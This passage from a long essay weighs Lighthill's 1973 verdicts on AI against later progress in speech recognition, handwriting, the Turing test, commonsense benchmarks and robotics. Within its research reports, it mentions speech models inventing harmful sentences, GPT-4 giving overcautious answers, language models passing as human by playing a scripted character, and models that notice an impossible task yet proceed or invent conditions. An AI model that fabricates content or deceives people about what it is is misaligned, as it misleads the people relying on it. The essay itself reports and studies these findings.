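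Learning from many speakers did not lead to a combinatorial explosion either. English has only about forty basic speech sounds. A program can learn these from all its recordings together and treat a new word as a new sequence of them, so doubling the vocabulary does not double what it has to learn about sound.

Speech recognition was slow to reach the market. *A Perspective on Speech Recognition* (1990), from Bell Laboratories, described commercial hardware that could recognise small vocabularies, such as digits, from any caller. Machines with vocabularies of several thousand words worked only for a known speaker, who also had to pause between words. Kai-Fu Lee's Sphinx program had recognised continuous speech from unfamiliar speakers in 1988, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, but nobody was selling a system for continuous speech in 1990, and for that reason Lam judged Lighthill's verdict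 on speech still valid that year. By 1997 people could buy a program that took continuous dictation in general English.

Speech recognition had still not reached human-level performance in the 1990s. Levinson (1995), in *Speech recognition technology*, introduced two papers which argued that steady improvement would close the gap, but he disagreed and called for a revolution in thinking. Price (1998), in *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?*, called the previous decade's progress remarkable but found that machines were still significantly worse than people and that even minor noise sometimes affected them badly.

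Levinson was at least half right. Around 2010, researchers began using large neural networks to score sounds in speech recognition programs, which cut errors by up to a third on some tests. Later networks converted sound to text without a separate dictionary or list of speech sounds. But neural networks for speech already existed when Levinson wrote, so much of the change came from faster processors and far more recordings.

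### The parity claims and today's error rates

Researchers measure these systems by word error rate:

(wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its speech recognition system had matched human transcribers on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers. The system and a professional transcription service each had an error rate of about 5.9 per cent. In 2017 IBM arranged its own human transcription, which had an error rate of 5.1 per cent, compared with 5.5 for IBM's system. Microsoft's system reached 5.1 per cent a few months later.

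So the human error rate used as the standard changed by almost a percentage point when someone measured it more carefully. The claims were true of Switchboard, an old and rather easy test, and IBM pointed out that most of its test speakers also appeared in the training recordings. On a harder collection of calls between friends and relatives, IBM's system had an error rate of 10.3 per cent, compared with 6.8 per cent for its human transcribers.

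Results on different accents and dialects showed how narrow that test was. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran recorded interviews with Black and white Americans through speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average error rate was 35 per cent for the Black speakers and 19 per cent for the white speakers. Most of the difference came from pronunciation and rhythm, presumably because the training data included too little speech like that of the Black speakers.

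By 2025 the best systems did much better, but the kind of recording still made a large difference. Canary-Qwen, which Nvidia released that July, then led a widely used public ranking. Nvidia reported error rates of 1.6 per cent on clear readings from audiobooks and about 10 per cent on both recorded meetings and company earnings calls. The calls come from many countries, and both their varied accents and their financial vocabulary add difficulty. When Nvidia mixed noise into the audiobook readings, the error rate rose to about 10 per cent where the noise was as loud as the voice and 31 per cent where it was louder. People make mistakes in these conditions too, so these figures alone do not show how far machines are behind people.

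Older programs usually replaced one word with another that sounded like it. Newer systems, which have learned to produce fluent text, may write a whole sentence that nobody spoke. For a doctor who relies on an automatic transcript, one invented sentence about a drug matters more than a dozen misspelled names. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues found invented text in about 1 per cent of the recordings they gave to OpenAI's Whisper, and 38 per cent of the inventions contained something harmful, such as violence or a false association. When its developers played Canary-Qwen only music and background noise, it wrote about 138 characters a minute, though some of the music may have included singing.

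Machines can now transcribe ordinary speech from clear recordings in well-covered languages. Pierce was wrong that this required intelligence comparable to a native speaker's, since the dictation programs of 1997 typed general English using little more than counts of word sequences. But he was right that sound alone is not enough. Progress depended on better guesses about what people were likely to say, and Canary-Qwen has a built-in language model.

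Laboratory results disproved Lighthill's verdict on small vocabularies within a few years. His remark about wasted money is harder to judge. It concerned spending before 1972, mostly on methods that later systems dropped, so the success of those systems does not refute it.

### Handwriting

In his comment on the report, the Edinburgh scientist Christopher Longuet-Higgins listed "the triumph of reading one's aunt's handwriting" among feats that draw on wide knowledge instantly. Handwriting is hard for a machine for much the same reason as speech. Letters run together, and one person's *n* may look like another's *u*.

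Lam thought Lighthill's verdict had been "mainly true" up to 1990. He made an exception for programs that verified signatures, expected programs that read postal codes to be next, and noted that Japanese systems could read clearly written characters. Work on postal codes was further along than he suggested. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories had trained a neural network on about 7,300 digits from American envelopes, without specifying which strokes it should look for. It misread 5 per cent of new digits, and fewer when it could pass doubtful ones to a person.

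During the 1990s banks began to use such networks to read the amounts on cheques, and the US Postal Service introduced machines that read whole handwritten addresses. A list of real streets and postal codes helped these machines, just as likely word sequences help a speech program. By the end of the century, Lighthill's "completely out of reach" had proved wrong for digits and addresses, where the possible answers are few, but it still held for letters and diaries.

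In 2024 the historian Mark Humphries and colleagues tested language models on handwritten English documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The models got 6 to 7 per cent of characters wrong. When a model also corrected a first transcription, the best result was under 2 per cent. The researchers considered this close to human accuracy. The main risk is again that a model may invent something plausible, such as by replacing an unusual spelling or name with a common one.

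### Winograd's blocks

After his list of disappointments, Lighthill added a postscript about a doctoral thesis that had made some researchers more optimistic. Terry Winograd, at MIT, had written a program that conversed in English about a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. The program carried out orders, refused impossible ones, asked what the user meant when an order was unclear, and answered questions about what it had done earlier.

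It did this by combining grammar with facts about the table. For example, the order "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could mean that the pyramid is on the block now and should go into the box, or that the block is in the box and the pyramid should go on top of it. The program looked for a blue pyramid already on a block. If it found one, it chose the first reading.

Lighthill admired Winograd's thesis, but noted that a large computer and very advanced programming had been only just enough for slow conversation about a tiny world. In that world, a program can resolve an ambiguity by proving which reading fits the facts. He wrote that the combinatorial explosion would severely obstruct any attempt to extend "the methods used" to a much wider subject. Sutherland replied that Winograd had drawn on ten years of earlier research and that others were already improving his tools.

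Lighthill was right about this, since nobody extended Winograd's methods to ordinary conversation. Lam found no sign by 1990 that they could work in a broad domain, and Winograd later became a critic of the approach.

### Why the explosion did not stop language models

What a language model has learned is spread over its weights, not stored as separate facts that it tries in combination. The amount of calculation for each piece of text depends mainly on the number of weights and the length of the text so far. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights and needs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight, or 350 billion, for each piece of text, whether the subject is toy blocks or Roman law. Training it on another thousand facts would change the values of the weights but not their number.

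The model also does not have to learn separately each of the combinations of facts that Lighthill was counting, because training finds patterns that cover a great many at once. Words that people use in similar ways get similar lists of numbers. If the model has learned from many sentences that a block can rest on a box, much of that carries over to a brick and a crate, even if no sentence it saw mentioned the two together.

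Winograd's program could prove which pyramid the user meant, while a language model makes a good guess that may be wrong. Combinatorial explosion also remains a problem when an exact answer must satisfy many interacting conditions, as in a hard timetable. Learning also took an enormous amount of computing, with about 300 billion trillion operations needed to train GPT-3. Even running the finished model to produce one piece of a word would have taken eight days on a computer like Winograd's, at perhaps half a million operations a second, if the computer could have stored the model. Lighthill had said that wide-ranging conversation might be "out of practical reach", and no method now known would have made it practical on the machines of 1972.

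### The Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing had proposed a test of conversation in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. He also predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure was a separate forecast, though people often treat it as the pass mark. Turing's criterion was whether the judge would be wrong as often as in a party game in which a man pretends to be a woman.

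Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran the three-party version in 2025. Their 284 participants were students and paid online workers, who played about 1,000 games. In each, a judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then chose the human. Anyone who guesses at random picks the program half the time. The results were:

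| Program | Judges who chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, told to play a character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without a character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without a character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a character | 21% |

The character was a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. GPT-4.5 did better than chance in that role, fulfilling Turing's forecast about twenty-five years late. Headlines such as PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* are based on this result.

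The dependence on instructions raises the question of whether the model passed the test or the researchers who wrote the character did. To address this, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had the model write its own instructions. They ran 36 games in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. The games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers had expected the judges to win, because Finnish has less training text than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Instead, 17 final judgements were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

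The judges most often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, but they were right in only two of the 23 exchanges where they did so. They did better when they asked about personal memories and feelings, or tested for known weaknesses of language models.

This result is less secure than it looks because the researchers counted the model as passing if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. With so few games, even fairly good judges might not have differed significantly. They were right in 17 of 33 decided games, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. The model also received the length of the human's answer and matched it, which removed one clue.

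Machines have done less well in other versions of the Turing test. *Who are you?* describes an online game with over 1.5 million players, in which people chatted with one partner for two minutes and then had to say whether it was human. When the partner was a program, they were right in 60 per cent of games. When Sharon Temtsin and colleagues followed Turing's instructions more closely in 2025, all but one of their participants identified GPT-4 Turbo, by then an old model, as the machine. In a test among rock climbers, Segersven and a colleague found a model fluent in climbing slang but unconvincing about fear.

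Voices may also be harder to imitate than text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that human judges classified spoken dialogues correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the best of nine AI judges.

A pass in any of these tests depends on the judges as well as the machine. Nearly a quarter of judges preferred ELIZA, which mostly turns the user's own words into questions, to a real person. Pierce remarked in 1969 that a program that understands nothing can fool some of the people some of the time. A machine can also do better on the test by hiding anything that would give it away, such as knowing too much. Passing cannot show that a machine reasons soundly, stays consistent for a week or can be trusted with a task. Whether conversation shows understanding is a separate question.

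Lighthill doubted that a program could use ordinary language over a wide range of subjects. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, millions of people have asked language models about whatever they liked, and the answers have usually been relevant even when they were wrong. These conversations are better evidence on his claim than a five-minute game, because his barrier did not require deception.

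### Lighthill's forecast for the century

Lighthill's broadest forecast was that nobody before 2000 would develop a highly general system that could learn and handle a large store of knowledge. He was right, and the first systems to fit that description reasonably well were the large language models of about 2020. He was also right that the 1970s were too early for teaching machines that converse. These predictions about timing were not obvious at the time, since some of the scientists who wrote to him expected a general intelligence in the 1980s.

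His report may have helped its own forecasts come true in Britain by discouraging research there. But American and Japanese researchers did not depend on the Science Research Council, and Japan spent heavily in the 1980s on its Fifth Generation project, which tried to build intelligent machines from logical rules. Lam reported that by 1988 even the project's optimists expected most of its goals to take far longer than planned.

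Lighthill's forecast that the field would split was partly right too. By the late 1990s researchers in speech, vision and translation mostly worked separately, with their own methods. They came together again when they adopted neural networks. The same basic design now handles text, sound and images, often in one system, and it came from neither engineering nor brain science alone. It is much closer to the general research that he put in category B and expected to decline.

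Lighthill was wrong to treat the combinatorial explosion as an obstacle to any system that organises a large body of knowledge for itself. It was an obstacle to programs that combine explicit facts step by step, and he had seen almost no other kind. His other complaint, that the intelligence in successful programs came from people, is still partly true, since language models learned most of what they know from text that people wrote. But in 1972 a programmer had to decide which facts mattered and how a program should use them, whereas nobody made those decisions for language models.

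## Can machines now do commonsense reasoning?

Commonsense reasoning means drawing the everyday conclusions about objects, people and events that almost any adult draws without study. Many researchers came to consider it the hardest barrier, because so many other tasks seemed to depend on it. Understanding Bar-Hillel's sentence about the pen requires it, as does Dreyfus's example of a bet on a horse race. People still disagree about whether machines can now do it. Language models have passed tests that their designers thought required common sense, yet in early 2026 most models recommended walking to the car wash to get a car washed.

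### The frame problem

In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to describe actions in logic, so that a program could work out the results of a plan, and ran into what they called the frame problem. *Frame Problem* (Lormand, 1998) illustrates it with a lamp. A programmer writes one rule that pressing a switch changes whether the lamp is lit, and another that selling the lamp changes who owns it. The program can then deduce that the lamp is on after someone presses the switch, but not that it still has the same owner, because there is no rule that pressing a switch leaves ownership unchanged.

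The programmer could add that rule, along with others saying that the switch doesn't move the lamp, repaint it or open a window. But with 100 actions and 1,000 properties, there are 100,000 combinations to cover, and in nearly all of them the action doesn't change the property.

It is surprisingly hard to express in logic that everything stays the same unless something changes it. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described a story in which someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a victim. A rule that keeps unexpected changes to a minimum allows the natural ending, where the victim dies. It also allows one where the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim lives. Each ending contains one such change, so the rule does not favor either.

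Raymond Reiter's 1991 solution needs only one statement for each property. For example, the lamp is on after an action if the action turned it on, or if it was already on and the action did not turn it off. This reduces 100,000 statements to 1,000. But somebody still has to list everything that could turn the lamp off, and the list is long if it includes power cuts and accidents.

Philosophers use the term "frame problem" for a broader problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes it as explaining how people make decisions using only what is relevant, without first considering everything that isn't. Reiter's logic doesn't address this broader problem, which is close to Dreyfus's argument about facts that nobody can list.

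### Writing common sense down

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, thought progress depended on doing the work that Bar-Hillel had called chimerical. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write everyday knowledge by hand as statements of logic. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported that his team had spent a person-century on the project and entered about a million statements covering roughly 100,000 concepts. That is about forty statements per person per working day.

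Logic saved the team some effort. Keeping 10,000 groups of living things apart would take some 50 million statements like "no mouse is a moose." The team could get nearly the same result with a single rule that two groups have no members in common unless one is known to contain the other. The program can then derive the separate facts when it needs them.

Finding the right derivation was harder. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, recalls that Lenat at first thought the main problem was searching for correct inferences, which is the combinatorial explosion again. Missing facts could also lead to strange conclusions. In a well-known story, Cyc's knowledge base included the fact that people have no electrical parts. After receiving the information that a man called Fred was holding an electric razor, Cyc generated a question about whether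 Fred was still a person while he was shaving.

Lenat expected hand-entry to be temporary. According to passages from an essay by Yuxi Liu that mjtsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, reprints, he predicted that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn by reading and to run its own experiments. He forecast this breakthrough repeatedly, and it never came. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the total after forty years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. (The company behind Cyc was secretive, so outsiders have had little evidence of any kind.)

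Cyc had paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which doctors could ask in ordinary English for patients who fitted a clinical study, and see the chain of reasoning behind each choice. But the project covered a narrow subject, and people had added specialist knowledge for it. Lighthill had allowed for this kind of success in 1973.

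### Winograd's pronouns

Researchers also needed a way to tell whether a program had common sense. In 2011 Hector Levesque, of the University of Toronto, proposed a test based on a sentence from the thesis in which Terry Winograd described the toy blocks: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence."

In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader needs to know something about why councils refuse permits to tell who is meant.

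Levesque called such pairs Winograd schemas and proposed them as a replacement for the Turing test. A program receives one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and identifies what the pronoun refers to. Guessing gets half of them right. So does any method that ignores the changed word, such as always picking the nearest noun, because it gives the same answer for both sentences and that answer is right for only one of them.

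A program might still succeed by noticing which words usually go together, so Levesque tried to exclude sentences where that would work. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast." This breaks the rule because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. A good schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", where changing "large" to "small" switches the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Ernest Davis, of New York University, wrote most of the early schemas and could write only about three an hour.

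The test implied that no program could pass it by statistics alone, without everyday knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Hofstadter, who had been wrong about chess, disagreed. He warned Davis by email in February 2011 that clever engineers would find brute-force tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving "the problem of understanding whatsoever".

At first, programs did poorly on the test. Six entered a contest in 2016, which began with 60 pronoun questions taken mostly from books. The organisers meant these to be about as hard as the schemas, but they were easier to collect because they did not have to come in pairs. The best program got 58 per cent, and none qualified for the second round, which would have used real schemas. Most of the entrants relied on hand-written knowledge that covered only the examples the organisers had already published, and these programs did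 no better than chance on new ones.

### How the test fell

According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first program to beat chance on the original schemas scored 57.1 per cent in 2018. In the same year Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le, at Google, did better with a simple method. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate, giving "because the trophy is too large" and "because the suitcase is too large", and used a language model to determine which sentence was more probable. This method was right 64 per cent of the time.

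Scores then rose quickly. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5 per cent by further training a larger language model on pronoun sentences. By November another group had reached 90.1 per cent, compared with about 95 per cent for people.

That group, led by Keisuke Sakaguchi, suspected that models were exploiting patterns in the questions, so it built a larger and harder test called WinoGrande. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) describes the process, which began with paid online workers writing about 44,000 questions. The researchers then trained many very simple classifiers on random parts of the collection and repeatedly removed questions that more than three quarters of the classifiers got right, reasoning that questions so easy for such simple programs must contain a giveaway. About 12,000 questions remained.

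People scored 94 per cent on WinoGrande, and the best model at first scored 79.1. A Google model trained specially for the task reached about 96 per cent in 2022, so programs caught up with people on this version too. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists a later score of 87.5 per cent for GPT-4, which had seen only a few examples. But Kocijan and Davis complain in their history of the challenge that many of WinoGrande's mass-produced questions break Levesque's rules.

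### Shortcuts and leaks

The scores do not show how the models chose their answers. Some of the original schemas contained clues that Levesque had tried to exclude. In one, a tree crashes through a roof, and "it" has to be repaired or removed. Roofs are usually repaired and trees removed, so a program can answer by association without working out what happened. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found 37 such sentences among the standard 273. That is too few to explain a score of 90 per cent, because a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57 per cent.

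Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested the objection more thoroughly in 2021. They counted a schema as solved only if the model got both sentences right, which random guessing would achieve a quarter of the time. They also checked whether models could answer from an incomplete sentence, and tested models without special training on pronoun questions. Performance fell considerably. However, Kocijan and colleagues point out that this work dealt with models trained for the task, so it leaves open how well later models trained only on general text perform.

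Memorisation is a separate worry, since the original schemas and their answers have been on the web for years. *WinoWhat* reworded the WinoGrande questions while keeping their meaning, and all the models it tested did significantly worse. But it also searched the models' training data for the original questions, and found that having seen a question made little difference. So the models were relying partly on the wording of the questions, but they were not mainly reciting answers.

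The challenge's organizers accepted that it was over. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Levesque's co-authors Davis and Leora Morgenstern, wrote that the test was easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but had failed to measure commonsense reasoning. They thought they had been wrong to assume that a machine must need everyday knowledge to resolve these pronouns because people do.

Critics can always make this objection after a machine passes a test, which is a good reason to be suspicious of it, but Hofstadter and several others had made it beforehand. However, Hofstadter's warning was about narrow tricks for one kind of sentence, and the method that succeeded turned out to be general. Similar models without the special training went on to answer questions about almost anything.

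### Dead from grape juice

Davis also worked with Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of language models, to find simple prompts that the models got wrong. In January 2020 Marcus published a set of failures by GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. In one prompt, there were six frogs on a log, two left and three joined, and GPT-2 gave the new total as seventeen. In another, the speaker had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, and GPT-2 gave their location as "my mom's house".

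In August 2020, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis published examples of GPT-3 failing at commonsense reasoning. In the most famous one, someone accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it, can't smell anything because of a cold, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." In another, about a lawyer whose suit is stained, GPT-3 had the lawyer wear a bathing suit to court. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3's grasp of the world was "often seriously off" and that more data of the same kind would not fix the problem.

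Nobody kept careful records of when models first got each prompt right. But in June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander retried many of them and found that GPT-3 could answer most of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and that a newer version of GPT-3 could answer most of those that the original had failed. Marcus replied that this proved little, because a company could train on the public examples, and he and Davis could easily write new ones that the models would fail. He argued that a correct answer to one question does not show that the underlying fault is gone.

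Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, made a stronger claim in a podcast interview in January 2022, one that covered every future model trained only on text. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. LeCun believed no text in the world explains this because it is too obvious to write down, and he said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text was "never gonna learn about this".

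LeCun's example held for less than a year. By the end of 2022, ChatGPT was giving users the right answer. His wider view, that text is too poor a source for a full understanding of the physical world, doesn't depend on this example, but he had used it as evidence. He had made much the same mistake as Bar-Hillel, who thought that somebody would have to write such knowledge down explicitly. A model can pick it up from what people write about trays, trolleys, trains and spilled drinks.

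The critics' reply about fixing examples is reasonable up to a point. But a critic who can choose the questions after seeing the answers will always find failures, and could find them in people too. Testing whether machines still have the fault requires new questions, chosen in advance and given to people as well as machines.

### Ordinary questions and trick questions

The best models caught up with people some time ago on questions that weren't written to trick them. In HellaSwag, a test published in 2019, the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a short description of an everyday event. People scored about 96 per cent, and the best model at the time scored 47. In 2023, OpenAI reported a score of 95 per cent for GPT-4.

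In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people on standard psychological tests of social reasoning. GPT-4 matched or beat them at recognising hints, irony and false beliefs, but was worse at recognising when someone had made a tactless remark without realising it. Its answers about these remarks were overcautious. GPT-4 answered correctly when the researchers asked which explanation was more likely, instead of what the speaker definitely knew.

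Models had more trouble with altered versions of familiar puzzles. In a standard test of false belief, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, has to rely on the label. Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent in 2023, and GPT-3.5 still predicted that the character would expect chocolate. When asked how a man and a goat could cross a river in a boat that holds them both, models from 2024 often added return trips for a wolf and a cabbage that weren't in the question.

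Researchers now collect trick questions of this sort into tests such as SimpleBench, which covers space, time and social situations. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7 per cent on it in 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had raised the record to 76.4 per cent by November 2025. The human score is 83.7 per cent, but Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* notes that this comes from nine people who answered some of the questions, which is too few to be sure that the seven-point gap is real.

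Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, sorted 100 questions into twenty kinds of trap. In one question, a user whose internet connection is down asks whether to google the solution or phone the provider. Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at length before answering, scored highest with 80.3 per cent, and GPT-4o scored 39.7. On questions that require recognising sarcasm or an indirect request, eight models averaged 57 per cent, although the best scored 80. The results for each kind of trap are rough because each had only five questions. The totals also imply that each model answered each question three times, not ten as the paper says.

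Tang calls the questions trivially easy for people but did not test them on anyone. That assumption is risky, as the most famous question of this kind shows.

### Walk or drive?

In February 2026 a question spread across social media: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? The answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, put the question to 53 models ten times each. Only five said "drive" every time, while 33 never did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic wash might require having the car there, but still chose walking.

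Opper also asked 10,000 people the same question, and 71.5 per cent of them gave the correct answer, "drive". People did better than 46 of the 53 models, but the five best models never got it wrong. Many of the people were presumably answering quickly and without much interest, as people also do with many real questions.

A single question is weak evidence because a model can get it right for a bad reason. In Opper's first trial, two Perplexity models said "drive" because they had calculated that the food a walker burns causes more pollution than the car. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to catch such answers by adding a second question, in which the user is going to the car wash only to buy a gift card. Walking is then sensible, so a model that says "drive" both times has not taken account of why the first trip required the car.

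The main test has 100 everyday scenarios, each in two versions that differ by a word or so. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" means the user can carry the object by hand. The table shows how often some of the ten models, and the people who checked the questions, chose the more demanding option in each version.

| | When it was necessary | When it was not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
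| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 87 |

A model that always chose the demanding option would score 100 per cent on an ordinary test, but its difference here would be zero. DeepSeek's model did about as well as the people by this measure, and the other nine models did worse. The comparison slightly favours people, because Li and colleagues kept only scenarios on which at least four of five raters agreed.

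### What still goes wrong

The car-wash mistake is the most persistent. Li and colleagues found that the ten models chose correctly 73 per cent of the time when some object had to be at the destination, compared with at least 92 per cent for other kinds of hidden condition. When the question was whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, only 46 per cent of the models' answers, on average, were "drive".

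Li and colleagues also tested how the choice depends on distance, using seven models whose internal probabilities are public and distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For a trip to a coffee shop, the models' preference for walking fell steadily as the distance grew, as it should. For a trip to the car wash, it should have been low at every distance because the car has to be there, but it followed nearly the same curve at a lower level. The need to bring the car shifted the models towards driving by a fairly constant amount, which was usually too little to change their choice at short distances. Six of the seven switched to driving only at some point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh chose driving at every distance, but mainly because its preference for walking was low for any trip, even 10 metres for coffee.

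The philosophers' frame problem has thus returned in a milder form. The models consider both the purpose of the trip and the distance without anyone listing the relevant facts. But they misjudge how much each should count, and here one of the two should settle the question by itself.

Models usually make this mistake despite having the relevant knowledge, although LeCun's idea that text leaves out the obvious may explain some cases, since few people write that a car must be present to be washed. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,145 requests that could not be carried out, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and hid the problem among numbers that invite a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, pointing out the problem and declining to go ahead in 54.8 per cent of cases. In another 13.5 per cent it noticed the problem but went ahead anyway,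 which GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did 44 per cent of the time. When the researchers took four models' answers of this kind and asked about the bare fact without the calculation, more than 90 per cent of the new answers were right.

These figures are a poor measure of how well models do in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept rewriting their questions until a strong model failed. They also didn't test any people. The newest models they used date from April 2026, so today's best models may do better.

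If models have the knowledge but fail to use it, better instructions might help. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Jo raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the car-wash question from 0 to 85 per cent by making it state the situation and the task before answering. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 with the same method. When the same instructions were part of a long prompt of the kind companies use in their products, the score fell to between 0 and 30 per cent. Wu and colleagues also got large improvements by telling models to check first whether a task was possible.

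All three results come from questions that do contain a trap, so they cannot show whether a model reasons better or is just more likely to assume there is a trap. Li and colleagues tested three similar instructions on four models using their paired scenarios, and only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved performance, by about four points. When told to list the necessary conditions, GPT-5.4 got no better at identifying real ones and listed more that did not exist.

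This second kind of error gets less attention than the car wash error but is more common in the paired scenarios. The models chose the demanding option unnecessarily in 12 to 39 per cent of their answers, compared with 10 per cent for people. In practice, they advise driving when walking would do, which is easy to overlook because nothing visibly goes wrong.

On ordinary written questions, the best models now reason about everyday life about as well as an average adult, the level most early critics had in mind. A few also match people on some, but not all, kinds of questions designed to mislead. But models are more likely than people to answer hard questions well and still fail at easy ones. A person who can explain contract law will almost never forget to bring the car to a car wash, so when a model answers difficult questions well, people tend to trust its simple advice more than they should.

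## Which claimed barriers still stand?

The car-wash question tests common sense in writing, where the worst result is bad advice. A machine that had to wash the car itself would face a harder problem, and physical skill is the oldest barrier that critics can still defend with good evidence. They also have a serious case on learning unfamiliar tasks, staying reliable over long pieces of work and doing research without supervision. (Machines still mistranslate small languages and make commonsense errors too, but there the disagreement is mostly about how often.)

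### Physical skill

Lighthill wrote that the difficulty of hand-eye coordination, even in simple situations, left "negligible hope of approaching human levels of achievement". He attributed this view to "some able research workers" who had always thought robots were unlikely to succeed, but nothing in his report suggests that he disagreed. He added that engineers were struggling to match what an octopus can learn. He accepted that machines could do single physical jobs, and praised an automatic landing system, built with conventional engineering, that landed large aircraft better than pilots did.

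In June 1973 the BBC recorded a debate on Lighthill's report at the Royal Institution in London. AIAI's *BBC TV* (2017), a University of Edinburgh page, lists his opponents as Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory. The programme's listing, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, describes him as very pessimistic about using computers, "even the very largest", to give robots anything like human intelligence. McCarthy's notes, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), survive in SAILDART, an archive of Stanford's old computer files. They make the same objection as his written review, that Lighthill had overlooked AI's main subject. The objection was fair, but it did not show that anyone could build a general-purpose robot.

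In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily play checkers or do intelligence tests at an adult level, but that it was hard or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for evolution to make these skills so efficient that we don't notice them. Abstract reasoning, he argued, is recent, so people find it hard although it may not be very complicated. Moravec expected robots to catch up within decades as computers became more powerful.

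Reasoning did come first, but moving around turned out to be much easier for robots than handling objects. In *Where Autonomy Works*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed the evidence on 14 tasks. Robots already deliver food, carry goods around warehouses and inspect underwater pipes commercially, while most tasks that need hands remain in the laboratory. They point out that a robot can be ten centimetres off when crossing a room, but not when picking up a glass.

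Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots pick up and move varied items with over 99 per cent reliability. That arguably meets Lighthill's standard of human-level coordination in "quite simple" situations. But a company can arrange a warehouse to suit its robots, which isn't possible for every home. As of February 2026, no general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad, or assembled a piece of furniture, by itself. The company Physical Intelligence trained its robots on each of a set of hard tasks, such as unlocking a door with a key, and reported an average success rate of about 52 per cent.

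Most such figures come from the companies that make the robots. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a more independent test of ten control programs on real two-armed robots. The 18 tasks included stacking bowls, hanging up mugs and plugging in a charger. The best program succeeded in 12.8 per cent of its 180 attempts. It stacked the bowls in six of ten attempts and never hung the mugs. Expert operators who drove the same robots by remote control succeeded every time, so the failures came from the control programs rather than the arms or cameras. The operators are a demanding standard because each had over 1,500 hours of practice, though people need far less practice to stack bowls by hand.

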